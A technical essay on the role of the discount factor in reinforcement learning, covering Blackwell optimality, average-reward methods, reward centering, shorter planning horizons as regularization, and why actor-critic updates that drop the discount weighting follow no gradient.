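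Assume that both routes return to state 0 after five steps, and that a reward on the first step has full weight. The reward of 2 arrives on the fifth step, so its weight is γ⁴. From state 0, going left every time is worth 1/(1−γ⁵), and going right every time is worth 2γ⁴/(1−γ⁵). The greedy agent therefore switches from left to right when 2γ⁴ = 1, at γ ≈ 0.841. If five full steps pass before the larger reward, its weight is γ⁵ and the agent switches at γ ≈ 0.871. Under either convention, going right earns twice as much per step because the loops have equal length.

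At γ = 0.8, the agent goes left. The table shows the discounted values around each loop when the agent keeps making the same choice.

| Steps since state 0 | Value when always going left | Value when always going right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 2.97 |
| Average | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The averages agree with the identity, since 0.2/(1−0.8) = 1 and 0.4/(1−0.8) = 2. But the agent has a choice only in state 0, where left has the higher value. Most of the advantage of going right comes from the states shortly before the reward of 2, which the agent visits only if it goes right. A greedy choice leaves out the action's effect on where the agent will spend its time, which J includes through d.

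At γ = 0.8, always going left has a higher value than always going right from all nine states, because every route leads back to state 0. It still earns half as much reward per step. The two averages in the table weight different states, so a policy can have a higher value in every state and still have a lower average reward. This does not depend on function approximation, since an agent with a complete table of values would also learn to go left. For greedy algorithms, as Naik and colleagues put it, the discount factor "actually changes the problem being solved".

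### How close to 1 is close enough

Raising γ above 0.841 solves the two-choice problem, and David Blackwell's 1962 theorem suggests that raising γ works in general. In any problem with finitely many states and actions, some policy is optimal for every γ from a certain threshold up to, but not including, 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal, and it also maximises average reward. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes the concept as a way to pass from discounted to average reward, and extends it to agents that care about risk.

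The theorem holds because only finitely many policies always take the same action in the same state. From a given state, the value of each of these policies is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios are either identical or cross finitely often, so their order stops changing once γ passes the last crossing below 1.

The threshold depends on the task. If the loops in the two-choice problem were 100 steps long, with the 2 on the last step, the threshold would be about 0.993, and an agent with the popular setting of 0.99 would choose the wrong loop. With 1,000 steps, the threshold would be about 0.9993. It also depends on the sizes of the rewards. In the original five-step loops, replacing the 2 with 1.01 raises the threshold from 0.841 to about 0.9975. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026), which studies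 two-player games, accordingly defines the threshold for a given set of rewards. An agent that hasn't yet gone round the loops knows neither their length nor their rewards, so it can't calculate the threshold.

A designer might respond by choosing a γ extremely close to 1, but learning then becomes harder. Naik points out in his dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward* (2024), that the variance of methods like Q-learning grows with a power of 1/(1−γ).

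Taking γ to 1 as a limit does not help either. For a fixed policy, (1−γ)v(s) approaches the average reward, so maximising that limit is the same as maximising average reward. A discounted algorithm can only solve the problem at γ = 0.9, then 0.99, then 0.999, without showing when γ has passed the threshold. Algorithms built for average reward do not need to choose γ. Some learn values without a discount, and others adjust the policy directly to raise its average reward.

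### Which stretch of time should count

The title of the 2019 paper claims more than its argument establishes. A designer can score each policy by its expected discounted return from the starting state, or from a fixed distribution of starting states. That score is a single number, so it ranks all policies, including those a network can represent, and maximising it is an optimisation problem, as is maximising average reward. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) defines the discounted objective this way, alongside average reward. Apart from a constant factor, both objectives are averages of the one-step reward. The discounted objective weights the reward at step t by (1−γ)γᵗ, while average reward weights all steps equally in the long run.

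Naik and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the starting state deserves no special treatment in a task that never ends, because the agent may never return to it and may spend the rest of the task in very different states. Suppose the agent with the two buttons starts in room A and uses γ = 0.5. From there, "always left" has a value of 1.33 and "always right" has a value of 1.00, although "always right" earns 50 per cent more per step in the long run. One step later the agent is in room B, where "always right" has the higher value. A constant γ therefore no longer guarantees time consistency when the agent can't represent every policy.

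This reply shows that value from the start is a poor score for a designer who cares about the long run. It still suits someone who prefers early reward, or whose agent has a constant chance of breaking down, because that person wants the early steps to count for more. The case against discounting therefore applies only to its use as a device to keep an endless sum finite, and discounting can still be read as a preference.

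Average reward has the opposite defect, since it ignores any finite stretch of time. A policy that earns nothing for a million steps and 1 per step from then on has the same average as a policy that earns 1 per step from the beginning. A policy that earns 1.01 per step after a billion empty steps ranks above both. This ranking is wrong for an owner who plans to replace the machine next year.

Part of the answer is to keep a second number, the differential value:

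ṽ(s) = E[ (r₀ − r̄) + (r₁ − r̄) + (r₂ − r̄) + … ]

The differential value of a state s is the total reward the agent collects from s in excess of its long-run average. In the example, a million unrewarded steps at the start lower this value by a million, so it distinguishes the two policies that earn 1 per step. As γ approaches 1, discounting ranks policies first by average reward and then, among those that tie, by differential value, so a Blackwell-optimal policy doesn't waste a million steps. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Blackwell optimality to choose the shortest policy among those with the highest success rate. Under this ranking, however, a slightly higher average outweighs any finite loss. To trade average reward against such a loss, a designer needs a fixed horizon or a γ below 1.

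Average reward also works best when mistakes are reversible. In his dissertation, Naik gives an example with two separate loops, one with a reward of 1 per step and the other with −1, where the same policy's average reward depends on where the agent starts. He excludes such cases by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. Yet one of his examples of a continuing problem is a Mars rover that hits a rock and has to work with a damaged sensor from then on. The rover can't go back to having a working sensor, so its long-run average reward may depend on what it did on a single early trip.

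### Subtracting the average from the rewards

Blackwell's work also explains why a high γ makes learning hard, and later researchers turned the explanation into a remedy. The discounted value of a state splits into three parts:

v(s) = r̄/(1−γ) + ṽ(s) + e(s)

The error e(s) vanishes as γ approaches 1. The first part is the same in every state, so it does not affect which action is best, but it grows without limit. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a loop of three states, A, B and C, that pays 3 on the move from A to B and nothing otherwise. At γ = 0.99, the values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. A network has to learn a number near 100 for every state before its estimates can show the differences of 1 or 2 between them. Subtracting the common 100 leaves 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

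Their method keeps a running estimate R̄ of the average reward and subtracts it from each reward r. After each step, the program computes the prediction error

δ = r − R̄ + γV(s′) − V(s)

and adjusts both V(s) and R̄ by a small multiple of δ. Naik and colleagues say outright which reading of γ they adopt. The goal is average reward, and the discount factor is "not part of the problem but an algorithm parameter".

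They tested the method with Q-learning on a queue of jobs with rewards of 1, 2, 4 or 8, where the agent accepts or rejects each job depending on how many servers are free. At γ = 0.999, the learned values were around 1,434 without centering and around 0.5 with it. Ordinary Q-learning collected less reward when γ came close to 1. With centering, performance didn't fall, and over a wide range of settings it kept improving up to γ = 1. Centering had the same advantage at high γ in two other tasks, moving a puck to changing targets and balancing a pendulum. In a game of catching falling fruit, ordinary Q-learning performed well with a high γ until they subtracted 2 from every reward.

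Subtracting the same amount from every reward in a continuing task lowers all values equally, so centering doesn't change which policy is best for a given γ. In the two-choice problem, an agent with γ = 0.8 still goes left. But centering makes it easier to use a γ above the unknown threshold. At γ = 1, the method becomes one of the average-reward algorithms in Naik's dissertation, and the threshold no longer has to be guessed.

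Results were less favourable on larger tasks. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained four widely used algorithms on 15 simulated robot tasks and compared γ = 0.99 with 0.999. The final reward rate was lower at 0.999 in 53 of the 60 combinations of algorithm and task, though not all the differences were statistically significant. In one version of a humanoid robot task, the gain over random behaviour was 42 to 75 per cent smaller at 0.999.

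Wan and colleagues then added centering, which improved the reward rate or left it about the same. Across the four algorithms, the average gain ranged from 9 per cent for PPO to 158 per cent for SAC, but a single swimming task accounts for most of SAC's gain. Without that task, SAC's average gain is about 7 per cent. Performance still declined as γ approached 1, though much less sharply than without centering. So even designers who want only average reward still have to tune γ, as one would expect to do with a device of the algorithm.

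The same study shows that policies behave differently when they are trained to treat a task as continuing. In some of the tasks, the simulator puts a fallen robot back on its feet and applies a penalty of 10. Wan and colleagues trained one set of policies on rewards only up to the fall and another on rewards after it as well. With SAC, the humanoid trained the second way received a reward of 8.0 per step instead of 6.2, and fell about 164 times in 10,000 steps instead of once or twice. Its reward was higher despite the penalties because it could move more aggressively between falls.

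Centering is unsuitable for tasks that end. If an agent in a maze receives a reward of −1 per step until it finds the exit, the best policy takes the shortest route. Subtracting the average reward of −1 turns every reward into 0, which makes all routes equally good.

### A goal that the planner never reaches

Discounting can also keep an agent from ever finishing a task that has an end. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) compare reinforcement learning with robot planning, where the robot usually minimises a physical cost such as time or energy and stops at the goal. They prove that if a robot can reach its goal but could also go round in a cycle, then for some costs and some discount factor, a robot that follows the optimal discounted plan never reaches the goal.

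Their example has six positions in a row, numbered 0 to 5, with the robot at 0 and the goal at 5. The robot moves one position left or right at each step, and moving left from 0 leaves it where it is. A move from position x costs x + 1, and after the goal there are no more costs. Walking to the goal therefore costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Staying at 0 costs 1 per step forever. With discounting, staying is cheaper when

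1/(1−γ) < 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴

| γ | Cost of staying at 0 forever | Cost of walking to the goal | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.43 | Staying |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13.11 | Walking |
| 1 (no discount) | Infinite | 15 | Walking |

The inequality holds at γ = 0.9 and fails at 0.95, and the two costs are equal at about 0.916. At 0.9, even a robot that starts at position 1 has a lower cost if it goes back to 0 and stays there (11 instead of 11.59). It keeps incurring a cost of 1 to put off the larger costs ahead. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that a careful choice of γ would prevent this, but they regard discounting as a heuristic that moves the planner's objective away from the true cost. Choosing γ also presents the same difficulty as Blackwell's threshold, because the safe values depend on the costs along the way.

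Using average cost doesn't automatically fix the example. If the task stops at the goal, every route that gets there has a long-run average of zero, whether it costs 15 or 15,000. Georgiev and colleagues also consider a robot that receives a bonus each time it reaches the goal and then returns to the start. If the return takes one step, a round trip without a bonus costs 15 over six steps, or 2.5 per step, while staying at 0 costs 1 per step. The robot goes to the goal only if the bonus exceeds 9. In problems with several routes, too large a bonus can make a short, higher-cost route better than a longer, lower-cost one, because the robot collects the bonus more often. Georgiev and colleagues instead advocate formulating costs that correspond to physical quantities and optimising those directly. If the task stops at the goal, the undiscounted sum is finite for every route that arrives and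 infinite for staying at 0.

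## Planning over a shorter horizon than the one that is scored

Discounting kept the robot in the last example from reaching its goal, but in Tetris it can raise a score that is not discounted. Petrik and Scherrer (2008), in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, trained Tetris players with different working discount factors γ_w and counted the lines they removed per game. A line counts the same whenever the player removes it, so the objective discount factor γ is 1. The players removed about 4,000 lines per game when γ_w was also 1, and slightly more than 20,000 when it was between 0.84 and 0.88.

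At γ_w = 0.86, the effective horizon is about seven moves. A line is ten squares wide and each piece has four squares, so removing a line takes 2.5 moves on average. A game of 20,000 lines therefore lasts about 50,000 moves. Players that gave significant weight only to the next few moves lasted about five times as long as players that weighted all moves equally.

### Errors from approximate values

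The players learned by approximate value iteration. It uses the same sweeps as ordinary value iteration, but estimates the value of a position from standard features of the board instead of storing it in a table. Petrik and Scherrer split the resulting loss into two parts. The discount error is the difference between the best possible values at γ and at γ_w. The approximation error is what the policy loses, measured at γ_w, because the estimated values are inexact. If all rewards lie between 0 and R_max, then

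discount error ≤ R_max · (γ − γ_w) / ((1−γ)(1−γ_w))

approximation error ≤ R_max · 2εγ_w / (1−γ_w)³

ε is the error of a single sweep as a fraction of the largest possible value, R_max/(1−γ_w). The formulas need γ below 1, so Petrik and Scherrer treat Tetris as a problem with γ just under 1, which Blackwell's theorem allows.

Lowering γ_w raises the first limit and reduces the second. In their example, γ is 0.9, R_max is 10 and ε is 0.01. The two limits add up to 180 at γ_w = 0.9 and to about 69 at γ_w = 0.77, where the sum is smallest. But no return in this example can exceed 100, so no policy can lose more than 100, and a limit of 180 is uninformative. Petrik and Scherrer criticize their own formula on similar grounds. They show that in any given problem the true approximation error grows no faster than a multiple of 1/(1−γ_w), so the cube in their formula greatly overstates how much lowering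 γ_w reduces that error.

The paper therefore adds an explanation for games like Tetris, where a reward arrives only once every 2.5 moves on average but the approximation introduces an error at every move. Planning over a shorter horizon then removes more error than reward. Even this argument predicts a gain only when the approximation is poor. If γ is 0.99, planning with a discount factor of 0.89 or below should help when ε is at least 0.4. The fivefold improvement is a solid experimental result, but the theory better explains why there was an improvement than why it was so large.

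### Errors from too little data

A planner with an exact table of values can also benefit from a shorter horizon if it has learned about the world from a small sample. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies a planner that estimates how likely each action is to lead to each state, then computes the best policy for this estimated model using a guidance discount factor, γ_w. The paper scores the policy in the real environment using γ, the evaluation discount factor. The planning loss is the largest amount, over all starting states, by which the policy falls short of the best one.

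Suppose the planner knows the rewards and has seen n outcomes of every action in every state. With probability at least 1−δ, the planning loss is at most

R_max · (γ − γ_w) / ((1−γ)(1−γ_w)) + (2R_max / (1−γ_w)²) · √( ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n )

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ_w under some transition probabilities. The first term is the bias, which has the same form as Petrik and Scherrer's discount error. It equals R_max times the difference between the two effective horizons, and no amount of data reduces it. The second term is the estimation error, which shrinks as n grows. For γ = 0.99:

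| γ_w | Bias term, in units of R_max | Factor in front of the square root, in units of R_max |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 200 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 800 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 20,000 |

Lowering γ_w from 0.99 to 0.9 adds a bias of up to 90 R_max but divides the factor on the estimation error by 100. For example, a problem with ten states and two actions has 1,024 deterministic policies. With 50 samples per state and action and δ = 0.05, the square root in the bound is at most about 0.37. The whole bound is then about 164 R_max at γ_w = 0.9 and 7,380 R_max at γ_w = 0.99.

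Both numbers exceed 100 R_max, the most any policy could lose, so neither is a useful forecast. Taken literally, the formula would favour 0.9 over 0.99 until the planner had about 330,000 samples per state and action, far more than such a small problem needs. But the formula gets the pattern right. As data accumulates, the bias stays the same and the estimation error falls, so the best γ_w should rise towards γ.

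### Fewer policies to fit to noise

A planner overfits when it chooses a policy because of chance variation in its sample. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between action A, which gives a reward of 0.5, and action B, which gives 0.4. After either one, it lands in a lucky state with a reward of 1 or an unlucky state with no reward, and then it chooses again. The true chance of the lucky state is one half for both actions, so A is better. But in five trials of each, the agent happens to see two lucky outcomes after A and three after B. In the estimated model, B therefore gives 0.1 less reward now but adds 0.2γ_w one step later, where γ_w is the planner's discount factor. A planner with γ_w = 0.99 chooses B and gets 0.1 less expected reward per choice than it would with A, while a planner with γ_w = 0.4 chooses A.

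With five trials per action, the planner with a discount factor of 0.99 chooses the wrong action in about 38 per cent of samples, and the planner with 0.4 does so in about 17 per cent. With 50 trials, these error rates fall to about 14 and 0.6 per cent. The short horizon helps here because the actions truly differ only in their immediate rewards. If B led to the lucky state 60 per cent of the time and A 40 per cent, B would be the better choice, but the planner with 0.4 would keep choosing A however much data it had.

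Jiang and colleagues generalize this by fixing the states, actions and rewards and counting the policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At γ_w = 0, there is only one such policy, as long as no state has a tie for the highest immediate reward, because transitions don't affect the choice. No policy leaves the set as γ_w rises. Unless every state offers the same highest reward, the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies when γ_w is close enough to 1. In the ten-state problem, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 policies.

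Raising γ_w can't remove a policy from the set, because slowing the environment down can offset the change. If a policy is optimal at γ_w = 0.9 for some transition probabilities, we can change the environment so that at each step the agent stays where it is with probability 10/11 and otherwise moves as before. At γ_w = 0.99, every policy is then worth exactly ten times what it was worth at 0.9 in the original environment, so the same policy is optimal. A higher γ_w may also add policies to the set, and an unlucky sample can make one of these look best.

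The number of policies affects the bound less than this argument implies. It appears inside a logarithm, so in the ten-state problem reducing it from 1,024 to one would shrink the square root by only about 30 per cent. Most of the hundredfold reduction comes from (1−γ_w)², which reflects how far an error in the transitions can spread through later values. The number of policies matters more in larger problems, because its logarithm grows in proportion to the number of states.

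*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same effect as a change to the estimated transition probabilities, similar to a prior that keeps the model from fitting scarce data too closely. Planning with γ_w = 0.9 instead of γ = 0.99 is equivalent to keeping 0.99 and assuming that the agent has a 1 in 11 chance at each step of jumping to a random state, whatever action it takes. The possible jump adds the same amount to the value of every action, so the best policy is the one for 0.9. Planning at 0.9 therefore amounts to assuming that actions influence the future less than estimated from the data.

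### What the experiments found

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions, scored at γ = 0.99. The planner learned from 5, 10, 20 or 50 random walks of ten steps each, an average of 2.5 to 25 observations per state and action. They drew 1,000 data sets of each size for each problem and tried values of γ_w from 0 to 0.99. The best γ_w rose with the amount of data in almost every problem, but even with 50 walks its average stayed below about 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps, compared with 100 for scoring.

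In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues tested a tree-search program that had an accurate simulator but could not search every possible future. They ran it on RockSample, a standard test problem, with 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated trajectories per decision. An intermediate search depth always collected the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of trajectories. The program generated its own sample by simulation, so the best horizon here depended on computing time.

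A planner with an accurate model and enough computation has no such reason to use a shorter horizon. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) examines that case and identifies properties of the rewards and transitions that limit how much loss a short horizon can cause.

### A lower discount as a penalty on values

Statisticians call a change that makes a method fit its data less closely, in the hope of doing better on new data, regularization. A common form adds a penalty on large numbers to the error that the method minimises. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that lowering γ_w in temporal-difference learning has exactly this effect. After observing a reward r and a next state s′, temporal-difference learning changes V(s) by

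α( r + γ_wV(s′) − V(s) )

where α is the learning rate. Taking the factor γ_w/γ outside the brackets gives

α(γ_w/γ) · ( (γ/γ_w)r + γV(s′) − V(s) − ((γ−γ_w)/γ_w)V(s) )

The first three terms in the brackets are an ordinary update with the full γ and larger rewards. The last term pulls V(s) towards zero, as a penalty of λV(s)² would with λ = (γ−γ_w)/(2γ_w). The two programs produce the same estimates at every step, and the proof also covers neural networks.

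For γ = 0.99 and γ_w = 0.9, the equivalent program multiplies rewards by 1.1, reduces the learning rate by 9 per cent and uses a penalty with λ = 0.05. Although λ is small, the penalty has a large effect. A state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever would be worth 110 with the larger rewards and no penalty. The penalty lowers the estimate to 10, the state's value at γ_w = 0.9.

Amit and colleagues tested when lowering γ_w helps, first on random four-by-four grids scored at a discount factor of 0.99. It substantially reduced the error in the estimated values when the data set was small, and it helped more when the data covered the states evenly. The penalty applies to a state each time it appears in the data, so it hardly affects rarely visited states, where estimates are least reliable, and doesn't affect unvisited ones. Lowering γ_w also helped more when the agent moved slowly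 from one part of the grid to another, because a short walk then samples the grid poorly.

On the grids, an ordinary penalty on the parameters, with γ_w left at 0.99, worked about as well as lowering γ_w, even though such a penalty does not express a preference about the future.

They also trained TD3, an actor-critic algorithm, on simulated robots for at most 200,000 steps and scored it by undiscounted reward. A γ_w of around 0.99 was best with 200,000 steps, and lower values generally did better with fewer steps. The results varied considerably between robots, and the ordinary penalty did better than the lower discount in some cases and worse in others.

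A lower γ_w fails when the only reward is far away. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) rules it out for tasks where an agent must reach a distant goal and receives few rewards on the way. At γ_w = 0.9, a reward 200 steps away has a weight of less than one in a billion, which is far too small to stand out from a network's errors. This is consistent with the sparse-reward argument about Tetris, because the next line there is usually only a few moves away.

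### Longer horizons in deep learning

Deep networks combine scarce data with approximation, so the effect of γ_w is harder to predict. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the deep Q-network to control a genetic algorithm, which solves a puzzle by trying random variations of its best solution so far. At each step, the agent decides how many variations to try. The score is the average running time divided by the puzzle's size, with no discount.

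They trained the agent on its original rewards and on rewards lowered by a constant to encourage exploration. The table gives the results for puzzles of size 200. The learning measure is the area under the learning curve, and lower numbers are better in every column. The best possible running time is 5.61.

| γ_w | Running time, original rewards | Learning measure, original rewards | Running time, lowered rewards | Learning measure, lowered rewards |
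|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.72 | 5.91 | 7.12 | 5.91 |
| 0.99 | 7.05 | 5.86 | 5.72 | 1.43 |
| 0.995 | 6.72 | 5.27 | 5.81 | 4.41 |
| 0.9998 | 5.88 | 3.53 | 5.90 | 5.57 |
| 1 | 5.86 | 3.53 | 5.90 | 5.61 |

With the original rewards, a longer horizon led to better policies. A good policy needs about 150 steps to solve a puzzle of size 100, so a horizon of 100 steps misses much of a run. But Nguyen and colleagues report that learning without a discount remained fairly unstable. Learning was fastest and steadiest with the lowered rewards and γ_w = 0.99, and a longer horizon with those rewards gave worse results. They suspect this is because lowering the rewards by a constant shifts the values by an amount proportional to 1/(1−γ_w), which becomes very large as γ_w approaches 1. The evidence for this is incomplete, since the network's updates grew large at first but then levelled off.

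Large amounts of data don't always remove the limit. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) trained agents for 8 billion steps on NetHack, a dungeon game that takes a successful human player tens of thousands of turns. PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, scored higher as γ_w rose to 0.9995, but its scores collapsed above that, probably because its return estimates became too noisy.

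### A preference would not depend on the sample

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the score always used γ = 0.99, but the best γ_w was higher with 50 random walks than with five. Collecting more data did not change what the designer cared about, so γ_w was not a measure of the designer's patience. Similarly, subtracting a constant from the rewards called for a lower discount factor in Nguyen and colleagues' work, although they still wanted the puzzle solved as quickly as possible. *Q(γ_H)* (2026) describes an agent that lengthens its planning horizon within a single training run as its confidence grows. The agent gained most in two control tasks where early learning needs a short horizon and later learning needs a long one, and gained little where a single fixed discount already worked well.

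The procedure for choosing γ_w also requires a separate objective. Jiang and colleagues recommend cross-validation, in which the planner computes a policy for each candidate γ_w from one part of the data and tests it on the rest. Over 10,000 random problems, this came close to the best fixed γ_w at every sample size. But the test has to score policies with γ, so a designer who had only γ_w could not use it.

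### The objection that the agent is still short-sighted

The designer's intentions don't change what the trained agent does. Anyone predicting the choices of a program that computes with γ_w = 0.9 should use 0.9, even if the designer wanted the largest undiscounted total. This matters most once training has stopped, because no further data will correct the policy.

A short planning horizon doesn't always produce short-sighted behaviour. The Tetris players with a seven-move horizon kept their boards playable for tens of thousands of moves, while those with no discount did not. Rewards can also guide an agent through a long task one step at a time. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) searches for rewards that keep the desired policy optimal at the lowest possible discount factor. In one task, a chain of 60 states with the goal at the far end, a reward of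 1 at the goal and −1 elsewhere allowed the discount factor to fall from 0.95 to about 0.92 before the desired policy stopped being clearly best. With a carefully chosen reward for every state, it could fall to about 0.21, where the agent gives little weight to rewards beyond its next step but still walks the whole chain.

A lower γ_w also doesn't always move behaviour further from what a patient designer wants. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where the agent goes left for very small and very large γ and right for values in between. This happens, for example, if left pays 1 at once and 4 after ten steps, and right pays 3 after two steps. The agent goes left at γ_w = 0.5, right at 0.8, and left again at 0.99. An observer who only saw it go left could not tell whether it was after the 1 or the 4.

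## Actor-critic programs that discount the critic but not the actor

The programs in the previous section each used a single working discount factor, but an actor-critic program can use two. In the most popular ones, the critic's factor γ_C is typically 0.99 and the actor's factor γ_A is 1. This combination matches neither the discounted return nor the plain sum of rewards, so it is unclear what such a program maximises.

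### Where the theorem puts the discount factor

The actor is usually a neural network whose parameters, a long list of numbers θ, determine how likely each action is in each state. Policy-gradient methods estimate the gradient of the score, which is the rate at which the score changes with each parameter. Moving θ a small step along the gradient raises the score.

The policy-gradient theorem gives the gradient of the expected discounted return from the start of an episode. Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, write it as

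∇J_γ(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · ψ(Sₜ, Aₜ) · Q_γ(Sₜ, Aₜ) ]

Here ψ(Sₜ, Aₜ) is the change in θ that makes the action at step t more likely, and Q_γ(Sₜ, Aₜ) is the expected return after that action, with discounting starting at step t. The update therefore favors actions with higher expected discounted returns more strongly.

The discount factor appears twice in the policy gradient. Inside Q_γ, it reduces the weight of rewards that come long after the action. The outer γᵗ reduces the weight of the whole update for actions late in the episode. This outer factor is needed because an action at step 500 affects only rewards from step 500 onwards, which the discounted objective multiplies by γ⁵⁰⁰ or less. At γ = 0.99, γ⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.0066. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the first 100 steps get 63 per cent of the total weight and the last 500 get less than 1 per cent.

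Most programs leave out the outer factor, γᵗ. Tang and colleagues give the usual argument, that it suppresses late steps far too much if the designer wants the undiscounted total. But only two choices are consistent with the theorem. Both γ_A and γ_C should equal γ for a discounted score, and both should be 1 for a plain sum. Setting γ_A to 1 and γ_C to 0.99 combines the actor's setting for a plain sum with the critic's setting for a discounted score.

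### PPO and its advantage estimates

PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, is the best-known program of this kind. John Schulman and colleagues introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). It collects a batch of steps with the current policy and estimates the advantage Âₜ of each action, meaning how much better the action was than the policy's average in that state. It then adjusts θ to increase

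(1/N) Σ min( ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε)Âₜ )

N is the number of steps in the batch, and ρₜ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function limits this ratio to the range from 1−ε to 1+ε. With ε = 0.2, for example, the program gains nothing by making a good action more than 20 per cent more likely based on one batch. After several rounds of adjustment, it collects a new batch.

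The formula in *Proximal Policy Gradient* (2020), which follows OpenAI's published code, also weights every step of every episode equally. The discount factor enters only through the advantage estimate Âₜ.

PPO usually computes Âₜ by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Philipp Moritz and colleagues had described in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). It starts from the critic's prediction errors:

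δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The second parameter, λ, lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the estimate uses one observed reward and relies on the critic for everything after it. At λ = 1, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the observed discounted return minus V(sₜ). With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, each error counts 0.9405 times as much as the one before, so most of the weight falls on errors from the next 17 steps or so.

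Both γ and λ shorten the estimate, but λ has no effect on the expected value of Âₜ if V is exactly right for the given γ, because all later errors then average zero. A γ below 1 changes the quantity the critic estimates, so even a perfect critic undervalues distant rewards.

The GAE paper explicitly treats the discount factor γ as a device of the algorithm. Its goal is the expected total undiscounted reward, and γ is "an algorithm parameter that adjusts a bias-variance tradeoff". For example, if 1,000 rewards each carry independent noise of the same size, discounting them at 0.99 reduces the variance of their sum by a factor of about 20. The paper adds that its method can also handle a discounted goal by absorbing the discount into the rewards, as Bowling and colleagues' designer did.

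### Slopes that belong to no hill

Leaving out the outer factor gives the update

F(θ) = E[ Σₜ ψ(Sₜ, Aₜ) · Q_γ(Sₜ, Aₜ) ]

Philip Thomas pointed out in 2014 that the expected update in these programs is not the gradient of the discounted return. Nota and Thomas later proved that in general it is not the gradient of any function.

Their example has two states. The agent starts in the first, where action a₁ leads to the second state and a₂ ends the episode. In the second state, a₁ pays 1 and a₂ pays nothing, and the episode ends after either. Each state has its own parameter, and the probability of a₁ is σ(θ₁) in the first state and σ(θ₂) in the second, where σ(x) = 1/(1+e⁻ˣ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The two components of the update are

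F₁ = γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂)

F₂ = σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)

where σ′ is the slope of σ. F₁ contains γ because the reward comes one step after the first choice. F₂ would contain it too if the program kept the outer factor, and the two would then form the gradient of γσ(θ₁)σ(θ₂), the discounted return.

If F were the gradient of a smooth function J, it wouldn't matter whether one differentiated J first by θ₁ and then by θ₂ or the other way round. But

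∂F₂/∂θ₁ − ∂F₁/∂θ₂ = (1−γ)σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)

Since σ′ is always positive, the difference is positive everywhere when γ is below 1. Therefore, no function has F as its gradient, even in a small region.

We can reach the same result by treating θ₁ and θ₂ as map coordinates and F as the slope of the ground. We can walk from a point where both probabilities are nearly 0 to one where both are nearly 1 by raising either parameter first. If we raise θ₁ first, the first leg is level, because the agent would still miss the reward in the second state, and the second leg climbs 1. If we raise θ₂ first, the first leg is again level, but the second climbs only γ. At γ = 0.99, the two routes give heights for the same endpoint that differ by 0.01, so F cannot be the slope of any landscape.

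The update still moves towards the best policy, under which both probabilities are 1, because F₁ and F₂ are both positive for any γ between 0 and 1. Nota and Thomas acknowledge that temporal-difference learning generally follows no gradient yet has useful guarantees in some settings, so they also ask whether the update at least leads to a reasonable policy.

### The worst policy under both scores

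In their second example, the agent makes two choices that affect its rewards, but it has a single parameter, so it must choose a₁ with the same probability p both times.

| Reward | After a₁ | After a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| At the first choice | +1 | −1 |
| At the second choice | −2 | +2 |
| One step after the second choice | +100 | −100 |

Always choosing a₁ gives +1 at once and 99 in total, so it is better for both impatient and patient agents. Nota and Thomas set γ to 0, so Q_γ includes only the immediate reward. The first choice contributes 2p(1−p) to the update and the second −4p(1−p). With the outer factor, the second contribution has weight 0 and p rises. Without it, the two sum to −2p(1−p), and p falls towards 0 from any starting point.

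The agent thus learns to choose a₂ every time. Its return is −1 at γ = 0 and −99 without a discount, and no policy has a lower return in either case. By contrast, an agent that takes a small early reward and misses a larger late one at least does well by the discounted return.

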